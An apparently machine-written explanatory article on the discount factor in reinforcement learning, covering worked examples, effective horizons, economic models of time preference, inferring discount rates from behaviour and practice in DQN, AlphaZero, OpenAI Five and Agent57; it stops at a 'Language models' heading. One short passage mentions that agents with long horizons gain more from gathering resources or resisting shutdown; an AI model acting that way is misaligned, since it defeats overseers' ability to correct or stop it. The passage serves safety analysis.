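# The discount factor in reinforcement learning practice and discounting as an agent's preference

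## What the discount factor is and where it enters training

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. After each decision the agent receives a number, the reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. Most of these algorithms use a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step the agent must wait for it. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90% of its full value and a reward two steps later for 81%.

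Researchers describe γ in different ways. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines discounting as a measure of how much the agent prefers rewards now over rewards later, which makes γ sound like a trait of the agent. *Markov flow policy* (2024) lists γ under "temporal engineering considerations". Both descriptions have some merit, since γ serves more than one purpose.

### A corridor with two exits

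A robot in a corridor can leave by either of two exits. The exit one step to its left is worth 3 points, and the exit five steps to its right is worth 10. The robot's position is the state, a move to the left or right is an action, and the points are the reward, which is zero everywhere except at the exits. A run from the starting cell to either exit is an episode. The robot's policy is the rule by which it picks a move in each cell, such as "always go right." The corridor is a Markov decision process, the field's standard mathematical model of a task, because the next position and the next reward depend only on the current position and the move.

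The return is the sum of rewards from a given step onward. Without discounting, going right returns 10 and going left returns 3. The discounted return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the next action, r₂ the reward for the one after it, and so on. The left exit pays on the first step, so its 3 points keep their full weight. The right exit pays on the fifth, so its 10 points shrink to 10γ⁴. At γ = 0.9 that is about 6.6 and the robot does better to go right; at γ = 0.5 it is about 0.6 and the robot does better to go left. The switch comes near γ = 0.74, where 10γ⁴ equals 3.

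*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents two such forks. In one, the better branch changes at γ = 0.5. In the other, the left branch is better for very small and very large values of γ, and the right branch for values in between. The preference can switch twice like this when one branch has both a small early reward and a large distant one. Raising the discount factor therefore does not always shift behaviour in one direction.

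Discounting also gives the agent a reason to hurry. With γ = 1, the robot can pace up and down before taking the right exit and still receive the full 10 points. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a navigation task that gives a single point on arrival, where wasted steps reduce the return only if there is discounting. A designer who wants speed could instead subtract a point for each step and leave γ at 1.

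### The one-step learning target

The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. For "always go right" at γ = 0.9, the cell beside the right exit has a value of 10, the cell before it 9, then 8.1, then 7.29, and the starting cell about 6.56. Each value is 0.9 times that of the next cell along. This is an instance of the Bellman equation, the general rule that the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state.

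A robot that starts without a map cannot compute these values, so it estimates them. Many algorithms keep a guess V(s) for every state s. After each step, which brings a reward r and a new state s′, they move the guess part of the way toward a target:

target = r + γV(s′)

new V(s) = V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The step size α sets how far the guess moves. The discount factor enters training in this target, where it multiplies the guess about the next state.

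Suppose every guess starts at 0, α is 0.5, and the robot keeps walking right. In the first episode only the last cell's guess changes, from 0 to 5, because the robot gets a reward only there. In the second episode the cell before it has a target of 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so its guess moves to 2.25. The last cell's guess then rises to 7.5. The reward's effect reaches one cell further back each episode and shrinks by a tenth at each cell. After enough episodes the guesses settle close to 10, 9, 8.1 and so on, counting back from the exit.

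Q-learning, a classic algorithm, applies the same method to actions. It keeps an estimate for each action in each state, and its target is r plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. In the starting cell, at γ = 0.9, the estimate for "right" approaches 6.56 and the estimate for "left" approaches 3. A robot that picks the action with the higher estimate turns right. It does no discounting when it moves, because γ was already used during training to compute the stored estimates it compares.

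### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

Imagine a task that pays 1 point on every step for ever. Its discounted return is H = 1 + γ + γ² + …, and everything after the first term is γ times the whole sum. So H = 1 + γH, which gives

H = 1/(1−γ)

An agent that did not discount would collect the same total in 1/(1−γ) steps, so researchers call this number the effective horizon. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) rearranges the formula to γ = 1 − 1/T, which corresponds to looking about T steps ahead. He also interprets 1−γ as the probability that the interaction ends at each step.

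The half-life, a second measure of reach, is the number of steps h over which a reward's weight falls by half. Setting γʰ = ½ and taking logarithms gives h = ln 2 / (−ln γ).

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Steps until the weight falls to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 13.5 | 58 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 298 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 2,994 |

When γ is close to 1, −ln γ is approximately 1−γ, so the half-life is about 0.69 times the effective horizon. Small changes in γ near 1 have a large effect on the horizon; raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes it ten times longer.

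Rewards beyond the horizon still count, because discounting reduces their weight gradually. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still has a weight of 0.37, and in the task that gives a point per step, more than a third of the discounted total comes from beyond the first 100 steps. *Markov flow policy* gives γ = 0.99 a longer horizon of 300 steps, because the weight there is about 0.05. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* defines the horizon as the number of steps that covers all but a chosen share ε of the total weight, which is log ε / log γ, rounded up. An ε of one half gives the half-life, 69 steps, and an ε of 0.05 gives roughly 300. The same agent may therefore have a horizon of 69, 100 or 300 steps, depending on the definition.

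The effective horizon is measured in steps, so its length in time depends on how often the agent acts. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is ten seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second and more than three months for a program that makes one decision a day.

### Why the mathematics favours a number below 1

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives two formal reasons for keeping γ below 1. The return stays finite, and the Bellman update becomes a contraction, meaning that each update brings any two sets of value estimates closer together.

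A finite return matters for tasks with no natural end, such as running a chemical plant. A policy that earns 1 point per step and one that earns 2 both have an infinite undiscounted return, so the plain sum cannot rank them. At γ = 0.99, their returns are 100 and 200. If rewards lie between zero and a maximum R, the discounted return is at most R/(1−γ). Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, calls such bounds integral to the theoretical guarantees for learning algorithms.

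The contraction takes a little more work. Take two rival tables of guesses, V and U, for the same task and the same policy, and replace every entry in each with its expected target, r + γV(s′) in one table and r + γU(s′) in the other. The rewards are identical and cancel when one subtracts. What remains in each state is γ times the average disagreement over the states that may come next, and an average cannot exceed the largest disagreement. Hence

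largest gap after the update ≤ γ × largest gap before it

Let U be the true value function, which the update leaves unchanged. The inequality then shows that each sweep through the table multiplies the error in V by at most γ, whatever the starting guesses. Zhao presents this as the standard proof that repeated updating converges on the true values. Cutting an error of 100 to below 1 takes at most 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and at most 459 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 the inequality no longer implies that the error shrinks. The guarantee is for exact tables, and Bista lists assuming that it carries over to neural networks as a practical pitfall.

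An engineer who cared equally about every hour of a plant's operation would still want a finite number to maximise and an update that converges, so neither reason for discounting depends on what anyone values. In tasks that are sure to end, neither reason applies. Zhao notes that a unique value function exists if γ is below 1 or if the policy reaches a terminal state from every starting point, so the robot that always walks right could learn with γ = 1. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a setting with a fixed maximum number of steps and no discount factor. The sum of rewards is finite anyway, and leaving out γ avoids a systematic bias toward short-term rewards.

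### Training discount, evaluation discount, time preference

The training discount factor is the γ in the learning target. The evaluation discount factor, γ_e, is the one in the criterion used to judge a finished policy, and it is often 1. The two can differ. Denis uses separate notation for them, so that one can write the value, at one discount factor, of a policy learned at another. *POMRL* (2022), a study of planning with imperfect models, likewise fixes the evaluation discount factor and searches below it for the "guidance" discount factor that produces the best plans.

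Video games show the gap clearly. Suppose an agent trains with γ = 0.99 and must choose between 10 points now and 20 points a hundred steps later. Under the training target, the later reward is worth 20 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 7.3 points, so an agent that has learned its values accurately takes the 10. The game's score is not discounted, so this choice leaves the agent 10 points worse off. *Markov flow policy* calls this mismatch "train-test bias" and notes that benchmarks, including the widely used suite of Atari games, mostly score agents without discounting. Zhao gives the usual reason for tolerating the mismatch, that deep reinforcement learning tends to be markedly more stable at a lower discount factor, even when the real objective is undiscounted.

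Time preference, δ, is the rate at which a trained agent itself values later outcomes less than earlier ones. Its choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones reveal this rate. The game agent that takes the 10 points behaves as if its time preference matched its training discount, but it might not do so everywhere. If every choice in training involved delays of only a few steps, discount factors of 0.99 and 1 would have ranked nearly all of those choices the same way, so training would have done little to determine how the agent chooses when the delay is a hundred steps.

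The distinction matters for AI safety because the benefits of gathering resources or resisting shutdown come mostly later, so an agent that values only the near future has less reason to do either. The horizon calculated from γ in the training code may not be the limit of what the agent cares about.

Even the corridor example gives reason to be wary of that inference. Robots trained with discount factors of 0.8, 0.99 and 1 can all learn the same policy, "always go right", so an observer could not tell from their moves in that corridor which discount factor each was trained with. Similarly, a robot that turns left may have been trained at 0.5, or at 0.99 without ever reaching the right exit during training. In the second case, it looks impatient only because it never found the 10 points.

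## Discounting as a preference of the agent

An agent is truly impatient only if delay itself makes it want an outcome less. If each step of delay multiplies an outcome's value to the agent by a fraction δ, then δ measures this time preference in the same form as γ, and an agent with δ = 1 is indifferent to delay itself.

In the economics paper *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including doubt that it will happen. They use "time preference" only for preferring a benefit sooner simply because it is sooner. Someone who takes 100 euros today over 120 next year only because the debtor may go bankrupt is discounting, but shows no time preference.

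### Where a constant δ comes from

The standard model goes back to a five-page article that the economist Paul Samuelson published in 1937. In this model a person values a sequence of outcomes x₀, x₁, x₂, … at

U = u(x₀) + δu(x₁) + δ²u(x₂) + …

where u(x), the utility of an outcome, is its worth to the person at the moment it occurs. Economists usually write δ as 1/(1+ρ) and call ρ the discount rate, so a rate of 5% a year corresponds to a δ of about 0.952. With rewards in place of utilities, the formula is the discounted return of reinforcement learning.

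Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, shows that Samuelson was mainly interested in measuring utility rather than patience, and that discounting was a step in his method. The method was to observe how a person spreads a sum of money over time, assume a constant discount rate, and infer what each amount was worth to that person. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a discounted sum of utility. Economists still adopted the model almost at once, which Frederick and colleagues attribute to its simplicity and its similarity to the compound interest formula.

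Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, gave the model a foundation by setting conditions on how a person ranks endless sequences of outcomes and working out what they imply. The central condition is stationarity. If two sequences begin with the same outcome, removing it and moving everything else one period earlier must not change which sequence the person prefers. Someone who prefers 1,100 euros in six years to 1,000 in five must therefore also prefer 1,100 euros in one year to 1,000 today, other things being equal.

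Koopmans also ruled out complementarity between periods, so that last night's dinner has no bearing on the worth of tonight's. In the resulting model, the value of a sequence is a weighted sum of the utilities in each period, with weights 1, w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on. Stationarity then fixes the weights:

1. Take two sequences with the same first outcome. Only the later periods can separate them, and those have the weights w₁, w₂, w₃, …
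2. Remove the first outcome from both. The same later outcomes now have the weights 1, w₁, w₂, …
3. The ranking must stay the same for every such pair, so the first list of weights must be a constant multiple of the second. Call the multiple δ. Then w₁ = δ, w₂ = δw₁ = δ², w₃ = δw₂ = δ³, and so on.

δ must be below 1 because the future is endless, not because of any of these steps. *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) repairs some technical flaws in the original proof and includes an explicit condition that a sufficiently remote future has little effect on preferences. With δ = 1, a small improvement in every period after the millionth would outweigh any loss in the first million periods, which violates the condition. Impatience follows here from wanting to rank endless sequences by a single finite number. Engineers had a similar reason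 to keep γ below 1, since it kept the return finite. Koopmans did not argue that the model was psychologically realistic or that people ought to follow it.

People often violate stationarity. Frederick and colleagues describe a typical reversal, in which someone prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30, but prefers 100 dollars now to 110 tomorrow. No single δ fits both choices, but hyperbolic discounting can, because its weight falls steeply at first and then more slowly.

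Weights of that kind can make an agent abandon its plans. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of an agent that weights reward at the current step by 1, at the next by 1/2 and at the one after by 1/3. It can buy a gym membership (−1), exercise (−16) and then enjoy the benefits (+30). At first the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the agent buys the membership. Once it has paid, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so it goes home without exercising. Only weights of the form δᵗ rule out such changes of plan in every case.

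### Which preferences fit a reward and a discount factor

Researchers in reinforcement learning have also taken preferences as the starting point and asked whether any reward function and discount factor could reproduce them.

In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) begins with the four standard axioms of expected utility theory, under which an agent ranks gambles by their average utility. He adds three axioms for decisions over time. The discount factor comes from one of these, dynamic consistency, which requires the agent to rank its plans for what to do after an action in the same order before and after it takes the action.

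The agent then has two utility scales for the same plans, one from before the action and one from after it, and both put all plans, and all gambles over plans, in the same order. Two such scales can differ only in their zero point and their unit, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. Hence

utility before the action = R + δ × expected utility after it

The shift of the zero point, R, acts as a reward, and the change of unit, δ, acts as a discount factor. Both can depend on the state and the action. The factor δ can exceed 1 for some actions because another axiom, horizon continuity, requires only that the influence of later outcomes fade in the long run.

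These axioms do not imply a constant δ, and Pitis gives an example that no constant can fit. A walker follows a cliff for ever along one of three parallel paths and can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, staying on the middle path 0 and staying on the high path 50, and plans that jump down later have utilities of their own. If a modeller fixes the discount factor at 0.9 and sets the rewards so that the best plan and each single-step departure from it get the right utility, staying on the high path gets −30 and staying on the middle path gets −20. This reverses the walker's preference between the two. Every other constant below 1 also fails. The walker's utilities satisfy all seven axioms, so the walker is rational by Pitis's standard.

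In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) examine the claim that all goals amount to maximising a sum of rewards. They start from an agent's ranking of histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. The four standard axioms are enough to define a kind of reward, namely the utility that each step adds to the history so far. However, this reward can depend on the whole history, and an agent may be unable to compute it from what it currently observes.

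A fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes this dependence on the past, and it does the main work in their theorem. Put the same step t in front of two histories A and B. The axiom requires the difference in desirability between them to change by a factor δ(t), whatever A and B are. If A is worth 10, B is worth 2 and δ(t) is 0.9, the difference of 8 must become 7.2. Preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when a reward r and a factor δ between 0 and 1 exist such that

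u(t followed by h) = r(t) + δ(t)u(h)

for every step t and history h. A constant δ(t) below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and δ(t) = 1 throughout gives undiscounted sums. A step with δ(t) = 0 cuts off everything after it, like the end of an episode. The preferences themselves determine which of these forms applies.

If δ(t) is allowed to exceed 1 and the other four axioms hold, the fifth is equivalent to the simpler axiom that adding the same first step to two histories never changes which one the agent prefers. This is very close to Koopmans's stationarity. Koopmans derived a constant discount factor because he also assumed no complementarity between periods, so the first outcome cannot affect how the agent trades off later ones. Without that assumption, the discount can depend on what has just happened.

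Some goals do not fit even the flexible form. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that wants a high total reward but dislikes variance. After a random payment of 0 or 1, it may want the opposite payment next, to even out the total. Its preference then depends on what it already received, which violates the fifth axiom unless the state records the first payment. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function also cannot express goals whose parts the agent cannot compare.

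### Reading δ from behaviour

Suppose an agent does have a constant δ, and that two points are worth exactly twice as much to it as one. Offer it 1 point now or 2 points five steps later. It is indifferent when 2δ⁵ = 1, so

δ = 0.5^(1/5) ≈ 0.871

If the agent waits, its δ is at least 0.871, and if it takes the single point, its δ is at most 0.871. A second offer can narrow this range. An agent with a δ of about 0.922 is indifferent between 1 point now and 1.5 points five steps later, so an agent that waits for 2 points but not for 1.5 has a δ between 0.871 and 0.922, or an effective horizon of roughly 8 to 13 steps.

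Short delays are a poor way to tell patient agents apart. Agents with δ = 0.99 and δ = 0.999 would both wait five steps to get two points instead of one immediately. If the delay is 100 steps, only the agent with δ = 0.999 would wait.

Likewise, an observer who sees a whole optimal policy can narrow δ down to an interval but cannot find its exact value. In 1966 Richard Smallwood proved that, in a task with finitely many states and actions, the discount factors from 0 up to 1 split into finitely many intervals, with one policy optimal throughout each. The policies for two neighbouring intervals differ in only one state, and both are optimal at the border.

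In *What is your discount factor?*, Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi turn Smallwood's result into a procedure for finding the discount factors at which an observed policy is optimal. They compare the observed policy with each policy that differs from it in a single state, and find the discount factors at which the two are equally good. Each comparison requires solving a polynomial equation, so there are finitely many such points. They then check whether the observed policy is optimal at these points and midway between them. The discount factors that pass may form several separate intervals, since the same policy can be best at low and high discount factors but not in between.

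In their worked example, with four states and two actions, the optimal policy changes at δ = 0.38 and again at δ = 0.91. An agent that follows the last of the three policies could have a δ of 0.92, which gives an effective horizon of about 12 steps, or a δ of 0.9999, which gives a horizon of 10,000. Every finite task has a top interval like this, starting at the Blackwell threshold, in which the same policy remains optimal as δ approaches 1.

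The range is much wider if the agent might be making small mistakes. When Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues required the same policy to achieve only at least 90% of the best possible value, it fitted every discount factor from 0.09 upward, so an observer who cannot assume perfect play learns almost nothing about δ from it.

Watching the agent in several tasks can narrow the range of discount factors that fit its behavior. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues simulated an agent with a δ of 0.9 in four tasks, changed the rewards and transition probabilities over 20 stages, and kept only the discount factors that fitted every stage. With 10 and 100 states, both ends of the remaining range rounded to 0.90. The range was 0.87 to 0.90 with 20 states and 0.87 to 0.91 with 50. These are good estimates, but the conditions were ideal, since the agent always played optimally with the same δ, and the observer saw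 its whole policy and knew all the rewards.

Knowing the rewards is a large advantage. Suppose that 2 points are worth four times as much to the agent as 1 point. The indifference point in the first offer then drops from 0.871 to 0.758, so an agent with a δ of 0.8 would wait, although the observer expected it to take the single point. Fievet notes that the same preferences over time can fit several utility functions, each with its own discount rate. The effect could be large in humans. In an experiment by Richard Thaler that Frederick and colleagues report, people were on average indifferent between 15 dollars now and 60 in a year, and between 3,000 dollars now and 4,000 in a year. If utility were proportional to money, the yearly δ would be 0.25 for the smaller amounts and 0.75 for the larger ones.

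Choices without delay can help measure an agent's utility separately from its discounting. For example, an agent may choose between a certain 1 point and a coin flip between 0 and 2 points, with either outcome received immediately. It prefers the coin flip if 2 points are worth four times as much to it as 1, and is indifferent if they are worth twice as much. This method works if the same utility function applies to both gambles and delays, as it does in the theorem of Bowling and colleagues.

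If the observer knows nothing about the rewards, optimal behaviour in a single environment places no limit on δ. Pitis proves that for any optimal policy under his axioms, and for every γ in [0, 1), some reward function makes that policy optimal. The reward for an action is its long-run utility minus γ times the expected utility of the best plan from the next state. At γ = 0 nothing is subtracted, so the immediate reward equals the action's long-run utility. The corridor robot with γ = 0 will go right if it receives 6.56 points immediately for a move right and 3 for a move left.

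Researchers who use inverse reinforcement learning to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour usually assume a form of discounting and try to recover the rewards. Skalse and Abate show that if the agent's discounting is not of the form δᵗ, even unlimited observation of its behaviour does not reveal enough about the rewards to identify the correct optimal policy. It is also unclear what "optimal" should mean for such an agent, because the gym member's best policy includes exercise when judged before the purchase but not when judged afterwards.

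### What else can look like impatience

Suppose an agent chooses 1 point now over 2 points five steps later. Even an observer who knows what the points are worth to the agent cannot conclude from this choice that it has a time preference, because several other explanations also fit. Experimenters who offer language models rewards at specified dates have to rule out these explanations too.

One is shallow planning, where an agent that looks only three steps ahead never discovers the 2 points. Skalse and Abate write this kind of planning as a discount function with a weight of 1 up to some number of steps and 0 beyond it. The two explanations predict different choices if the later reward is raised to 1,000 points. An agent with a δ of 0.8 now values that reward at about 328 points and waits, while the shallow planner still takes the single point. If the observer instead tells the agent about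 the later reward, an agent held back only by its search should wait even for 2 points.

Doubt about whether a reward will arrive lowers its value by the same arithmetic as time preference. If an agent choosing between 1 point now and 2 points in five steps believes that the later reward has a 13% chance of being lost at each step, it puts the chance of the reward surviving at 0.87⁵, or just under one half. The expected value of the 2 points is then slightly less than 1, so even a perfectly patient agent takes the single point. The economist John Rae described this effect in people in 1834, when he attributed the free spending of sailors and soldiers to their dangerous occupations. Guaranteeing delivery of the 2 points distinguishes a doubtful agent from an impatient one. If both believe the guarantee, only the doubtful one switches to the later reward.

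An agent may also have learned a habit of finishing fast, perhaps because its training subtracted a point for every step. In most tasks, finishing sooner also brings the reward sooner, so the test needs options where it doesn't. One option pays 1 point immediately but makes the agent work for five more steps. The other ends the task immediately and pays 2 points five steps later. The agent will take the single point again if it chose it before out of impatience, but will choose the later payment if it only wants to finish.

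Finally, the goal itself may have an end date. An agent that wants the highest possible score by step 100 gives full weight to every point up to then and none to later points, which no constant δ can describe. At step 97 it takes 1 point now over 2 points five steps later, because the larger reward would arrive at step 102. Given the same offer at step 10, it waits for the 2 points, while an agent with a constant δ below 0.871 takes the single point both times. A shallow planner also makes the same choice both times, because its planning limit moves forward as it does.

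## How practitioners choose the discount factor

Engineers usually choose a training discount factor as they choose other settings of a learning algorithm, by training agents with several values and keeping the one that scores best. The score is normally a win rate, a success rate or an undiscounted total of rewards, so it is calculated without the discount factor being tested. In a footnote to *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) say that they want agents to earn as much undiscounted reward as possible and that they use a discount factor only because it makes learning easier.

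### From steps to seconds

A common starting value is 0.99. DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces Q-learning's table of estimates with a neural network, used this value when it learned to play Atari video games from screen pixels. The games run at 60 frames a second and DQN picks a new action every fourth frame, or 15 times a second. Its effective horizon of 100 steps therefore lasts a little under 7 seconds.

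DeepMind judged DQN by its undiscounted game score over episodes of up to five minutes. During training, though, a point scored one minute later counted only about one ten-thousandth as much as an immediate point.

The same conversion from steps to seconds works for any agent:

horizon in seconds = step length in seconds / (1−γ)

If DQN acted on every eighth frame with the same γ, its horizon would double to 13 seconds. To keep the original horizon, an engineer would have to square γ, lowering it from 0.99 to 0.9801, because one long step replaces two short ones. A value that worked at one step length may therefore fail at another. Andrychowicz and colleagues varied γ and the number of skipped frames in the same experiment because they grouped settings they suspected of interacting.

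### AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and Agent57

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, was trained without discounting, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 1. Its only reward came at the end of the game (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss), and its neural network learned to predict that result. DeepMind also evaluated it without discounting, by its results in matches against other programs.

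Discounting could have made AlphaZero play worse. Suppose it had used γ = 0.99 per move, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1, and faced a choice between a certain win 100 moves later and a gamble that wins immediately 70% of the time and otherwise loses. The certain win would have been worth 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37 and the gamble 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so AlphaZero would have gambled and lost 30% of such games, all of which it could have won.

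OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, and beat the world champions in April 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they raised its discount factor during ten months of training. A step lasted 0.133 seconds and a 45-minute game took about 20,000 steps. The horizon began at 60 seconds and ended at 840. The formula above converts these horizons into discount factors:

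| Horizon (seconds) | γ | Horizon (steps) | Weight of a reward 45 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.9978 | 450 | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 180 | 0.9993 | 1,350 | 0.0000003 |
| 360 | 0.9996 | 2,700 | 0.0006 |
| 840 | 0.9998 | 6,300 | 0.04 |

The engineers wanted the agent to win, and they measured progress by its win rate and TrueSkill, a rating based on game results. Yet at the start of a 45-minute game, even the longest of these horizons gave the final victory only 4% of its full weight, so nearer rewards had to guide the agent's early play. The training reward also included points for events such as collecting resources and killing opponents, and Berner and colleagues say these extra signals were important for successful training.

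They tested the horizon directly by taking an agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continuing its training at several others. Longer horizons gave higher win rates against the original agent, up to the longest they tried, between 6 and 12 minutes, although the gains tapered off. They used a skilled agent because they did not expect a beginner to plan far ahead.

A second full training run suggests that the last increase in the horizon was unnecessary. The agent, Rerun, started with a horizon of 180 seconds and moved to 360 after about three weeks. It was winning more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five before its horizon reached the planned 840 seconds. Berner and colleagues had adjusted their settings whenever progress seemed to stall. They lacked the computing power to test each change separately, and they do not claim that the values were optimal.

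No single discount factor suited every Atari game. In Skiing, the player must pass through a series of gates as fast as possible. Each missed gate adds five seconds to their time, but the only reward comes at the end of the run. An earlier agent called R2D2 could beat the human benchmark at Skiing with γ = 0.9999, which gives a horizon of about 11 minutes, but the same setting made its learning very unstable across the full set of games.

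*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) avoided this compromise by training 32 policies together, with discount factors from 0.99 to 0.9999. Each policy also had its own weight on a curiosity reward, which the agent received for reaching unfamiliar situations. Policies with a high weight on curiosity had lower discount factors, because curiosity rewards arrive far more often than game points.

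The 32 policies were chosen by a bandit algorithm, which tries options with unknown rewards and gradually favours those that yield the highest rewards. It picked a policy at the start of each episode, the agent followed that policy throughout, and the undiscounted game score served as the bandit's reward. The bandit used only recent episodes, 160 of them during training, because the best choice could change as the agent improved.

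In Skiing, Agent57's bandit quickly settled on a high discount factor. In Gravitar and several other games, it began with exploratory, short-horizon policies and moved to longer horizons later. Agent57 was the first learning agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games of the standard Atari suite. It passed the benchmark in Skiing last, after 78 billion frames, and the researchers attribute this delay to the high variance of returns at a high discount factor.

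Agent57 included other improvements, so Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested the choice of discount factor separately by adding several discount factors and a bandit to R2D2, without curiosity rewards. The number of games above the human benchmark rose from 52 to 54. On ten especially hard games, the average score rose by nearly 20 points, with each game's score capped at 100, which is human level.

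| System | Training discount factor | Length of a step | Effective horizon | How researchers judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.99 | 1/15 second | 7 seconds | Undiscounted game score |
| AlphaZero | 1 | One move | No limit | Match results |
| OpenAI Five | About 0.9978, rising to 0.9998 | 0.133 seconds | 1 to 14 minutes | Win rate and TrueSkill |
| Agent57 | 0.99 to 0.9999 across 32 policies | 1/15 second | 7 seconds to 11 minutes | Undiscounted game score |

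### Tuning a fixed or rising discount factor

Andrychowicz and colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents to control five simulated bodies, such as a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. They compared over 50 design choices, including the discount factor. For each value of γ, they varied related settings at random and looked at the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly the best score an engineer could expect after trying 20 random combinations of those settings.

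*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning? A Large-Scale Empirical Study* reports that performance depended heavily on γ and that 0.99 did reasonably well in all five tasks. It recommends starting there and tuning γ separately for each environment. Its score was the undiscounted return, measured every 100,000 steps and averaged over the whole run, so it also rewarded fast learning. A discount factor that led to a slightly worse policy sooner could therefore beat one that led to a better policy later.

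A longer horizon often makes learning less stable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) reports this for an agent that adjusts a genetic algorithm while the algorithm tries to turn every bit in a string into a 1. Discount factors above the default of 0.99 helped with long-range planning but made training less stable, and the resulting policies tended to take longer to finish the task. The usual explanation involves the variance of the return, covered in the next section.

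One way to ease the trade-off is to begin with a short horizon and lengthen it. François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015), in *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with DQN. After every 250,000 training steps they applied the rule

new γ = 1 − 0.98 × (1 − old γ)

Each update lengthens the effective horizon by about 2%. The discount factor reached 0.99 after 20 million steps, which implies a starting value of about 0.95. The horizon thus grew from roughly 20 steps to 100.

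At that point they compared the agents with others that had used a discount factor of 0.99 throughout, averaging five runs per game. The rising discount factor increased the average score from 7,960 to 13,031 in Q*bert, from 8,699 to 9,741 in Beam Rider and from 846 to 996 in Enduro. The score in Breakout barely changed.

The average also rose in Seaquest, from 4,072 to 6,095, but only because two runs scored above 11,000. The other three scored about 2,580, lower than any run with a constant discount factor of 0.99. François-Lavet and colleagues warn that a low discount factor reduces exploration, so an agent can get stuck with a mediocre strategy.

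The main benefit of the schedule seems to have been speed. After 50 million steps, agents trained with it were ahead in three of six games and slightly behind in the other three. They were ahead in all six only when the researchers also reduced the learning rate over time. When γ kept rising past 0.99 while the learning rate stayed fixed, scores fell sharply because the network greatly overestimated its future rewards. DQN's 7-second horizon was close to the longest its learning process could handle with those settings.

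### Learning the discount factor

An algorithm can also adjust γ automatically as it trains. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, treat the discount factor as something to learn from experience, by repeating four steps:

1. Update the agent on a batch of experience, using the current γ.
2. Measure the updated agent on the next batch, using a fixed reference discount factor γ′.
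3. Calculate how a slightly different γ in the first step would have changed that measurement.
4. Move γ a little in the direction that improves the measurement.

The agent's value estimates predict a return that depends on γ, so they could become outdated whenever γ changes. Xu and colleagues therefore give the neural network the current γ as an extra input, which lets it learn estimates for different discount factors.

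They illustrate the method with a chain of ten states. Every other state gives a fixed reward of 0.1, and the states between them give random rewards that average zero but are typically much larger than 0.1 in magnitude. The task is only to predict the return, and each state can have its own discount factor. The algorithm learned high discount factors for the steady states and low ones for the noisy states. A low discount factor cuts off the return at a noisy state, so the random rewards do not obscure the small steady ones. The future is worth the same throughout the chain, and the discount factors differ only because some states are harder to learn from.

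In their Atari experiments, the researchers used a single learned γ for all states because separate values had brought no significant benefit in early trials. The method set a new record at the time for average performance on the 57 games. Researchers still have to choose a discount factor, though, because they must pick γ′, the one used in the score that selects γ. For a prediction task they suggest γ′ = 1, which matches an undiscounted goal. For training an agent to act, they recommend a reasonable stand-in for the true objective, so the score may still discount future rewards, but with a different factor from the γ it selects.

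A network can also learn values for many discount factors at once. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), Fedus and colleagues found that this improved Atari scores even when the agent chose its actions using only the estimates for the largest discount factor. Learning the other estimates served as an auxiliary task, an extra prediction problem that helps the network form useful internal representations. OpenAI Five also had an auxiliary task with its own discount factor, in which small additional networks predicted whether a character would soon help destroy an enemy building, with a horizon of two minutes.

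None of these agents had a single training discount factor from which an observer could infer a time preference. Agent57 used a range of them, OpenAI Five's changed during training, and Xu and colleagues had an algorithm adjust theirs. In each case, the researchers kept whatever worked best by another measure.

### Language models

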